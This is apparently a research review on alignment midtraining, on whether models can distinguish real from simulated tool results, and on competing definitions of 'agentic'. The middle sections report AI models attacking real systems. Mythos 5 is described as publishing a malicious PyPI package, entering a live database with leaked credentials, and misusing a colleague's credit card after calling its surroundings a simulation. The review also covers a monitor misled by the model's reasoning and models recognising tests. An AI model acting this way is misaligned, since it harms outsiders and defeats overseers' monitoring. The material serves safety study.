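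Another experiment in the same paper is more striking but has held up less well. The team fine-tuned two models on identical chats expressing a taste for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one model was trained on documents attributing the taste to a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents attributing it to a love of America. Each model then extended its explanation to subjects such as art or politics. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the experiment with more models, and the effects varied a lot. Llama showed the strongest American effect but no affordability effect, while Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. The replication concerns opinions about cheese and politics, so it doesn't overturn the misconduct result, but it is a reason not to expect the method to work equally well on every model.

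A team at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on single-turn advice chats led to what the team calls mild to significant improvements on all four safety tests, two of which involved tools. The team also warns that a model can score well on such tests either because it declines to make a harmful call or because training has damaged its ability to make calls at all. To avoid confusing the two, they started from earlier versions of the model and checked that it kept its coding skills.

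OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a model similar to o4-mini that was trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the right action, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On tests with tools, it behaved no better overall than a model trained without the documents, or one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. This is consistent with the success with Qwen, where documents alone also did far less than documents followed by chats. It suggests that training on documents about good behaviour needs to be followed by practice in that behaviour, even if the practice is only in conversation.

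### What carries over

The refusal studies test whether a model will carry out a harmful request from a user, often one who is trying to manipulate it, while the honeypots test whether it will start something harmful itself. A model could easily improve on one and not the other. No team has yet given the same chat-trained model both kinds of test.

Ordinary refusal training and the advice chats also teach different things. Refusal training shows a model many requests and the words for turning them down. The advice chats show it weighing who would be hurt, who has the right to decide and what else could be done, and those considerations apply equally to sending an email. Before the advice training, a typical Claude response in the blackmail scenario called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead with it. After the training, Claude's reasoning went through five options and rejected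 blackmail as a betrayal of "basic ethical principles".

Training on plain refusals can also affect a model's tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on just 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, with no tool calls in either. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while at least 95% of harmless requests still led to one. The other four gave no clear result. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled calls, and one lost about a fifth of its useful calls, the problem that the Google DeepMind team describes. This is only a pilot, with one training run per model.

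The idea that chat training teaches a character is harder to test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on constitution documents and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. That fits a general change in how the model predicts an AI will behave. But the trained model's answers about Claude's beliefs differed from its answers about its own, so it had not fully taken on the character it learned about.

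Even the best of these results cover a narrow set of situations. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test, but when Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they found other kinds of misconduct in newer models. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

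*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) proposes training on the actions themselves. At each step, its method, MOSAIC, makes the model plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. A judge model compares whole trajectories, so a harmful call in the middle counts even if the final reply is polite. The gains differed from model to model.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no training can make actions safe. Instructions for doing something dangerous are harmful whoever reads them, so a model can learn to recognize them from the text. But whether an action is harmful often depends on who authorized it, which the model's context may not show. Cancelling order 4417, for example, helps the customer who placed it if they asked for the cancellation, but is harmful if anyone else did. The paper concludes that software outside the model should give it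 only the permissions it needs and check every tool call.

This advice is sound for the shop but too strong as a general claim. Blackmailing an engineer is wrong regardless of who authorized the email account, and training on a few million tokens of chat made Claude much less likely to do it. Training still leaves some bad calls for the harness to catch. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden calls and remove personal data from tool results, the share of runs that exposed such data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt, depending on the model. The models attempted the forbidden calls about as often as before.

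## Whether a model can tell real tool results from simulated ones

A tool result reaches the model as tokens, and nothing in the tokens proves where they came from. If a simulated database returns exactly the text that the shop's real database would have returned for order 4417, the model receives the same input and computes the same probabilities for its next token. Even a more capable model could not tell the two results apart.

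Bayes' rule shows what the model still has to go on. For a tool result $r$,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid r)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid\text{real})}{P(r\mid\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}$$

A perfect imitation is as likely as the real service to produce any given result, so seeing the result doesn't change the odds that it is real. Suppose 99% of the tool results in a model's training came from simulated tools, and the model starts from those odds. A clue that is 50 times as likely to appear in a real result as in a simulated one raises the probability of "real" only from 1% to 34%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 96%. But such clues are rarely independent, because a replica that gets one detail right will probably get the next one right too.

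### Clues and expectations

Most simulated tools have flaws, which can be clues that a result isn't real. If an order goes back to "packed" after being cancelled, that suggests a simulator that keeps no record of earlier calls. A customer list full of tidy names and round balances looks invented, and real logs contain clutter that a simulator working from a short description tends to leave out. These clues aren't conclusive, since real databases sometimes return stale data and developers fill real systems with fake customers for testing.

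A model can also look for live information that is hard to fake, such as a website's cryptographic certificate, which an impostor shouldn't be able to use. But it has to check the certificate with a tool, and the tool's result is also text that could be simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 5 considering that the "ok" from its certificate check might be made up. A stronger test would ask for something hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a long number, which the model could multiply out in its own reasoning. Correct factors would suggest that a computer had run a program to find them, though any websites the computer could reach might still be copies.

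When the clues are mixed, the model's conclusion depends heavily on what it expects. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks this may bias its models toward assuming they are in one when they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior as acceptable. In one case, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because the environment was only a sandbox. It was right that it was in a sandbox, so nothing in the episode would have taught it to doubt that belief.

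### True information taken for fiction

Pretraining can create a similar expectation. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18, the model insisted that it was 2024 and called news articles, images and search screenshots fabricated. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines and accepted the date.

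Even with live search, a model can still doubt that its results are real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post from February, gives examples of Gemini 3 Pro doubting its search results. When the blogger asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its reasoning had treated the news snippets from 2026 as signs of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it called the results "almost certainly simulated", suspected it was being tested and decided to answer as if they were true. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer this way, but it used a lot of time and tokens. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on LessWrong, describes a chat in which the model's reasoning denied that Gemini 3 existed.

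The most likely cause is that Gemini's pretraining text mentioned late 2025 almost entirely in forecasts and fiction, so a news page with that date looked like another forecast or piece of fiction.

### Attacks on real systems

Gemini's disbelief mostly wasted time, but Claude models that misjudged their surroundings in cybersecurity tests broke into real systems. Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four such incidents, all in *capture-the-flag* exercises, where an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

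Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model generally described the internet as simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

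Anthropic later showed each tool result from this run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%. This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias toward assuming a simulation. The copies had to answer the question, and they hadn't read the original model's instructions, which ruled out internet access and so gave it a sensible reason to expect a simulation.

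But the instructions can't explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, it did so in only about 15%, although the instructions were the same and there was more evidence that the internet was real.

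After its practice target shut down, an unreleased research model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed too fast, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then broke into a third party's system and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

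The other two incidents didn't depend on the model believing that anything was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. An early version of Opus 4.6 also treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise but never called them simulated.

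Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described the attacks as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to reasoning biased toward whatever justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it considers behavior like Claude's in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

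### Whether the belief changes what a model does

If a mistaken belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the incidents and rerunning the models from key points.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Reruns that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
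| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The percentages aren't comparable between models, because "went ahead" covers anything from reading a company's public pages to attacking it. With signs of a real system, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it took the action just as often. Only an explicit statement that the system was real deterred it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real, responded to a lack of permission.

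A separate incident allowed a second test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organizations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

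Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute reran that case with up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work. The edits suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every rerun. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 reruns.

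The position of the text may explain why one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test when 16 edits failed in the institute's. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, while the institute's edits were in a summary. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

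Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though people who use such assistants have these files too. Every invalid argument favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is hard to explain as ordinary confusion. However, both teams simulated the tool results in their longer reruns, so a model that suspected a simulation in those reruns was correct.

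*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two other studies of this question. Knecht and others found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention a test. Hua and others trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Together with the reruns, these studies suggest that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior, but that its written statements don't reliably show when this happens.

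### How often models recognize a simulation

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that models recognize tests, both in their answers and in their activations. They used pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a direction in the activations of six open models. At each model's best layer, this direction could correctly pick out the test prompt from a pair containing one test prompt and one ordinary user's prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that it recognized a test, and the two measures were only weakly related. The study doesn't show that these models could tell a real database from a mock one, because it used chat prompts without tool results and its honesty tests read rather differently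 from everyday chat.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 Preview was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention unprompted that it was being tested, but both could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

In a larger experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, eight models attempted cybersecurity challenges in 100 scenarios, with Claude Opus 5 simulating their surroundings. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Every model except Astra described services such as the code-sharing site GitHub as real more often than as simulated.

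Astra was right, but the experiment used only simulated tools, so a model that called everything fake would also score 100%. Testing whether Astra can tell the difference would require real results too. Mythos 5 has made both errors. It called the real internet simulated in Anthropic's incident, and in this experiment it more often called simulated services real.

A model may also suspect that someone is testing its conduct, which is different from suspecting that its tools are fake. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of its answers. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and behaved better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment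 and how much from better recognition of the test. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for similar reasons.

### Acting as if the consequences were real

Mistaking a simulation for reality usually costs some unnecessary caution, and for anyone testing a model it is the preferable error. Mistaking reality for a simulation can harm strangers. Suppose that finishing an exercise has a benefit $B$, and that the action needed does harm $L$ if the target is real, which has probability $p$. Going ahead makes sense only if

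$$B>pL,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{B}{L}$$

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, $p$ has to be below 0.1%. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less", but even 1% is ten times the 0.1% limit.

The natural remedy is for a model to act as if the consequences were real unless it is certain that they aren't. This fits Anthropic's concern about models treating aggressive actions as acceptable in a simulation, since they may not be able to tell whether they are in one. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Gemini 3 did something similar when it answered from search results that it thought were simulated, and the only downside was the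 time and tokens it used.

The drawback can be greater for an agent. A capture-the-flag exercise consists of attacks, so a model that treated every target as a stranger's computer couldn't do it. A more workable rule would permit the model to attack only the systems named in the task, whether or not they are real. Opus 4.7's response to the banner suggests that models can follow such a rule at least some of the time. But a model needs clear instructions to follow it, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

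Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without practice tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. The model earned a reward on these tasks only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. Employees may instead have preferred the released version because it had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake and doubts that they caused much laziness. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

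A model's mistaken belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead software that checks its actions. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Caution is easier for a model that has an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic reran the research model with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working.

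## Competing definitions of "agentic"

A company that advertises an agent may be selling a tool-calling loop, a fixed sequence of steps that includes one language model, or a team of models that pass work to one another. Each of these fits at least one published definition of "agentic". The definitions differ partly because the word already had two nearly opposite meanings before anyone applied it to language models.

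### The word before language models

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the psychologist Stanley Milgram described experiments in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this, and in some versions about two-thirds of them went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram thought they had entered an *agentic state*, in which a person sees himself as "an agent for carrying out another person's wishes" and stops feeling responsible. He contrasted this state with autonomy. Psychologists still argue over his explanation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends it, but acknowledges that the obedient volunteers blamed the scientist only slightly more than they blamed themselves.

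Another psychologist, Albert Bandura, used "agentic" to describe people who direct themselves. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) traces this usage to a 1986 book. Bandura's *Agency*, a short statement of the theory, lists four abilities: forming intentions, looking ahead, regulating one's own behavior and reflecting on one's own thinking. It also describes *proxy agency*, in which people get others with the right knowledge or means to act for them.

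Current usage draws on both meanings. A customer who asks the online shop's model to cancel an order wants it to carry out the request, as Milgram's agent would, and to work out the steps without help, which is closer to Bandura's meaning.

Computer scientists had their own definition by the 1990s. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) described a "weak" notion of an agent as a system that runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative. One of its examples is the *softbot*, a program that works in a software environment by "issuing commands and interpreting the environment's feedback". For example, it could use commands to move a file or list a folder. Today's coding agents are very similar, except that they use a language model.

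Agents also attracted commercial excitement then, as they do now. Wooldridge and Jennings cite a consultancy's forecast that the agent industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000, and they warn that "agent" could become a "noise" term. They also repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers.

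Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal definition to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a consequence of their broad definition. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room.

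Wooldridge also counts the thermostat as an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter with nearly the same title as the 1995 paper. He reserves "intelligent agent" for systems that can be flexible, for instance by dropping a plan when circumstances change.

The word reached a much wider public after ChatGPT. Searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" rose from late 2022 and jumped from November 2024, according to Google Trends data that Darous cites. By September 2025 Simon Willison had collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which the share of organizations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% within 2025. Some of that rise may be relabeling, since a company that renamed its chatbot an agent could then truthfully report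 that it had deployed one.

### Five definitions

Most current definitions belong to one of five families, which differ in what they require.

The *loop definition* is the shortest. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives it as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal gives the loop a stopping point. It doesn't have to come from a user, because in some products one model sets goals for another. Willison also rejects memory as a separate requirement, since the context already holds the earlier steps. The definition doesn't specify how many calls the model must make or how difficult the goal must be.

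Under the *control definition*, a system is an agent if the model decides what happens next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, defines agents as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and *workflows* as "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths". A workflow can still contain a loop. In one of the essay's examples, a model translates a literary text, a second model criticizes the translation, and the first tries again. These steps may repeat several times, but the system is a workflow because a programmer decided in advance that criticism follows translation.

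In another of Anthropic's workflows, a central model splits a job into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. This one is harder to classify because the model chooses the parts while the system is running, which resembles directing the process. Anthropic still calls it a workflow, presumably because code fixes the broader order of splitting, working and combining. The line between workflows and agents therefore depends on how much of the process a programmer must fix for a system to count as a workflow.

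OpenAI researchers had proposed the *degree definition* in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define *agenticness* as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, and divide agenticness into four components:

- *Goal complexity* covers how hard the goals are for a person and how wide a range of them the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject.
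- *Environmental complexity* covers the range of settings, tools, people and time spans that the system can handle. An expert at every board game beats an expert at chess alone.
- *Adaptability* is the ability to deal with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a phone system that follows fixed rules.
- *Independent execution* is how reliably the system works without human help. Shavit and colleagues' example is a car that can drive itself in certain conditions.

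The paper gives no units or weights for combining these components. Without weights, one system is clearly at least as agentic as another only if it does at least as well on all four:

$$A\succeq B\iff A_i\ge B_i\ \text{ for every component } i$$

Many pairs of systems fail this test. A chatbot that answers legal and programming questions has more complex goals than a chess program, but the chess program can finish a game unaided, while the chatbot waits for the user after every reply. Neither is more agentic overall unless someone decides how much each component counts. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalog of agentic systems, also treats "agentic" as a combination of properties, each present to a significant degree. One is *underspecification*, the ability to achieve a goal without being told exactly how.

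OpenAI now uses a looser *delegation definition* in public. Its press material for an October 2025 event, quoted by Willison, describes an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". In the 1990s, IBM had defined intelligent agents as software acting "on behalf of a user or another program with some degree of independence". Neither definition mentions a language model, a tool or a loop, or specifies how much independence is enough. OpenAI's product names don't clarify the definition either, since "ChatGPT agent", launched in July 2025, operated a web browser, while the company's Agents SDK was a kit for building tool-calling loops.

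Some business people go further and use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee. Willison objects that software can't take responsibility for a decision as an employee can. This is a good objection to replacing employees with software, but it doesn't stop people from using the word that way.

The *team definition* requires more than one agent. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, an AI agent is a single system, whereas "agentic AI goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compared the features that existing definitions mention most often. The OECD's summary of that report, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, concludes that "AI agents" and "agentic AI" are not interchangeable. According to the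 summary, both pursue goals with some autonomy and act on their surroundings, but agentic AI consists of several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with little supervision.

Sapkota and others made a similar contrast in the title of their 2025 taxonomy, *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*. But the definition Darous quotes from it is vaguer. It describes a "paradigm" that gives AI agents the ability to analyze their situation, learn continuously and show emerging levels of autonomy. A single agent could satisfy that definition. Inria (2026), a paper from the French research institute's branch in Chile, lists multi-agent collaboration among the traits all its definitions share, but neither Willison's definition nor Anthropic's mentions it.

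Under the team definition, it can be unclear whether a system is one agent or several. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a computer's files. One part of it compresses files, another backs them up, and a third puts the program to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part qualifies as an agent, so Sumpy is both an agent and a multi-agent system. Similarly, if Claude Code starts a second copy of its model to search some files, it arguably changes from an AI agent to agentic AI until the search is finished.

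Definitions also differ on how "agent" relates to "agentic". Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents, so every agent is agentic but some agentic systems are not agents. Under the OECD's definitions, a lone agent is not agentic AI. A single coding model with a terminal is therefore a standard example of an agentic system for Anthropic but not agentic AI for the OECD, although the two would probably agree on what the system does.

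### Regulators' definitions

Public bodies have to decide which systems their guidance covers, so they need at least a partial definition of "agentic". Darous collected European definitions in August 2026. The table lists them alongside those of the OECD and of Singapore's January 2026 framework, which Raji and Bashir quote.

| Body | "AI agent" | "Agentic AI" |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example through function calls | Sometimes, a more sophisticated arrangement of several agents |
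| ICO, Britain's data protection regulator | Software or a system that carries out tasks with varying autonomy | A language model or similar model combined with tools |
| AEPD, Spain's data protection authority | An AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives | One or more agents with different reasoning patterns |
| EDPS | A single system that performs certain tasks autonomously | Several coordinated agents |
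| CIANum, a French advisory council on AI | A program that uses AI models to make decisions or carry out actions | The same thing, and the council's preferred term |
| OECD | Perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools as needed | Several coordinated agents working over long periods |
| Singapore | No agreed definition, but usually plans and acts over several steps | Systems that use agents to plan across several steps |

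Some of these definitions, read literally, cover far more than their drafters can have intended. The ICO's definition of an agent fits a payroll program, and the AEPD's fits a chatbot without tools, since answering a question is an objective. Darous points out that the surrounding text usually narrows the meaning, because nearly all the regulators' examples are built on language models.

A more serious disagreement concerns search. An Inria article that Darous quotes says agentic AI is characterized by "autonomy in action (rather than merely access to information)", but Singapore's framework gives searching the web as an example of taking action. A research assistant that reads fifty web pages and writes a report could therefore be agentic under Singapore's framework but not in Inria's sense.

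### Seven hard cases

The five definitions agree on few of the cases below. The fixed pipeline is a program that collects the online shop's new reviews every night, has a model label each batch in one call, and emails the complaints to the owner. In the simulated case, no files change and no tests run. In the last case, a person asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a computer problem. The chatbot suggests a command, the person runs it in a terminal and pastes the output back, and the chatbot suggests another. The entries for degree are rough estimates.

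| Case | Loop | Control | Degree | Delegation | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | Low | Arguable | No |
| Fixed pipeline, one model call | No | No, a workflow | Low, but independent | Yes | No |
| Chat assistant that searches repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | No |
| Coding model in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | No, unless it starts helpers |
| The same model, every result simulated | Yes, if a simulator counts as a tool | Yes, but without real feedback | Unclear | No | No |
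| Thermostat | No | No | Very low | Yes, read literally | No |
| Person runs the chatbot's commands | Unclear | Mostly | Low independence | No | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomy", which can mean independence from people or independence from instructions written in advance. The nightly pipeline has the first kind, since it can run unattended for years, but it only follows programmed steps. In the case of the person with the terminal, the model picks each step freely, but a human has to carry it out. The delegation definition requires independence from people and the control definition requires independence from prewritten steps, so they classify both cases in opposite ways. The coding model has both kinds of autonomy, which is why it is a clear example under four of the five definitions.

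The pipeline is also hard to classify under Anthropic's terms. It fits the definition of a workflow, which would make it an agentic system, but the same essay presents a single well-designed model call as an alternative to agentic systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has a scale whose lowest agentic level, as Darous describes it, begins when a model's output can direct the workflow. The pipeline would reach that level if the model's label decided whether an email went out, even though a programmer would still have written both branches.

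Whether a chatbot without tools meets OpenAI's definition depends on what counts as work. A chatbot that translates a contract has done something a client would pay for, with no help from the user. The definition can be read to include such a chatbot, though OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, since the original ChatGPT would then qualify.

The thermostat passes the delegation test for the same reason. It keeps the room warm on the owner's behalf without further instructions. It also repeatedly measures and acts in pursuit of a goal, so the loop definition excludes it only because Willison defines an *LLM* agent. That restriction is sensible for engineers, who would gain nothing from including heating controls. But a thermostat and a coding agent both run in a loop. They differ in that the thermostat chooses between two actions by a fixed rule, while the agent's model can write a command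 that no programmer anticipated.

#### Searching and simulation

The searching assistant easily passes the first two tests. Shavit and colleagues use almost the same example, and they consider a model that can browse the internet and revise its queries based on the results more agentic than one that can't. Someone who shares Inria's view would reply that the assistant has only read things.

In 1994, the softbot's designers had already separated sensing from acting. They classed commands that list files as sensors and commands that move files as *effectors*, the means of changing the environment. A search tool is a sensor by that standard. Franklin and Graesser's test is whether a system acts on its environment so as to affect what it senses later. Each search changes what the assistant reads next but not the web itself, so the assistant passes only if choosing where to look counts as acting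 on an environment.

Regulators have good reason to distinguish assistants that can only read from those that can also make changes, because a read-only assistant can't cancel the wrong order. But a tool that fetches web pages can sometimes do more than read, since opening a link can confirm a subscription or delete a record. A definition based on effects therefore has to depend on what each tool can do, because the tool's name may be misleading.

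When tool results are simulated, definitions based on what a model does can lead to different answers from definitions based on what it achieves. The model still calls tools in a loop and directs its own steps, but the user has no repaired program at the end, so the system isn't agentic under the delegation definition. The degree definition could go either way, because "achieve complex goals in complex environments" might refer to the simulated setting or the real one.

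Anthropic's essay adds that agents need "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as a tool result, to judge their progress. A simulated result looks like a real one but contains no information about the actual code. A model trained on simulated results can still reasonably be called an agent, because Franklin and Graesser define agency relative to an environment and accept creatures that exist only in a computer's memory. By their definition, the coding model is an agent in the simulator's world, though it has no effect on the files that the simulator is imitating.

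An invented result fails the loop definition, however realistic the transcript looks, because no tool has run.

### When a person runs the commands

Suppose the person in the last case wants to know why a laptop has run out of disk space. The chatbot suggests a command that lists the largest folders. The person runs it and pastes the output, which shows 90 gigabytes of old backups. The chatbot then suggests a command to delete all but the newest backup, and the person runs that too.

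The information flows just as it would in a tool-calling loop. The output comes from a real disk rather than being invented, and the chatbot's second suggestion depends on it. If the person copies everything exactly, the same commands run in the same order and delete the same backups. Whether this meets the loop definition depends only on whether a person can serve as the harness. Strictly, a person can't, because a harness is usually defined as software, but the person is doing the same job more slowly.

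The two arrangements also differ slightly for the model. The pasted text arrives as a user message instead of a tool result, and people leave lines out. The chat context also lacks tool definitions, and Pan and colleagues found that the format of these definitions can weaken a model's refusals. A model might therefore decline to suggest a command in a chat even though it would have run the same command in a harness.

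The bigger difference is that the person can refuse. A record of the session might show twenty suggestions and twenty identical commands, as if the person only relayed them. It doesn't show whether the person would have run a twenty-first command that erased the disk. Someone who understood the commands would have refused, but someone who was copying without reading might not have. The control definition doesn't account for this difference, because the model directs the steps in both cases until the person objects.

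Older definitions put more weight on whether a system needs a person. Franklin and Graesser write of an agent that "No other entity is required to feed it input", and that it doesn't need anyone to interpret and use its output. The chatbot fails both requirements. It also fails Wooldridge's definition of autonomy, which requires a system to act without the intervention of humans "or other systems". The model in an ordinary tool-calling loop fails that definition too, since it produces only tokens and depends on a harness for everything else.

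The agent in an ordinary loop can sensibly be read as the model and the harness together. That reading doesn't help much with the laptop. The chatbot and the person together certainly sense the disk and act on it, but the person would count as an agent without the chatbot, so we can't infer anything about the model from the pair qualifying. The pair also doesn't clearly satisfy the team definition. Darous describes users who start each of their AI agents by hand and carry information from one to the next, so a multi-agent system can rely on a person to carry some information, but the things being coordinated in that case are already agents.

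In Milgram's sense, the agentic party might be the person using the chatbot. Someone who types the chatbot's commands without understanding them is carrying out its instructions, and may well feel that it is responsible for the result. The comparison is limited because the user chose the goal and can close the chat without defying anyone, whereas Milgram's volunteers let the experimenter set both the goal and the steps.

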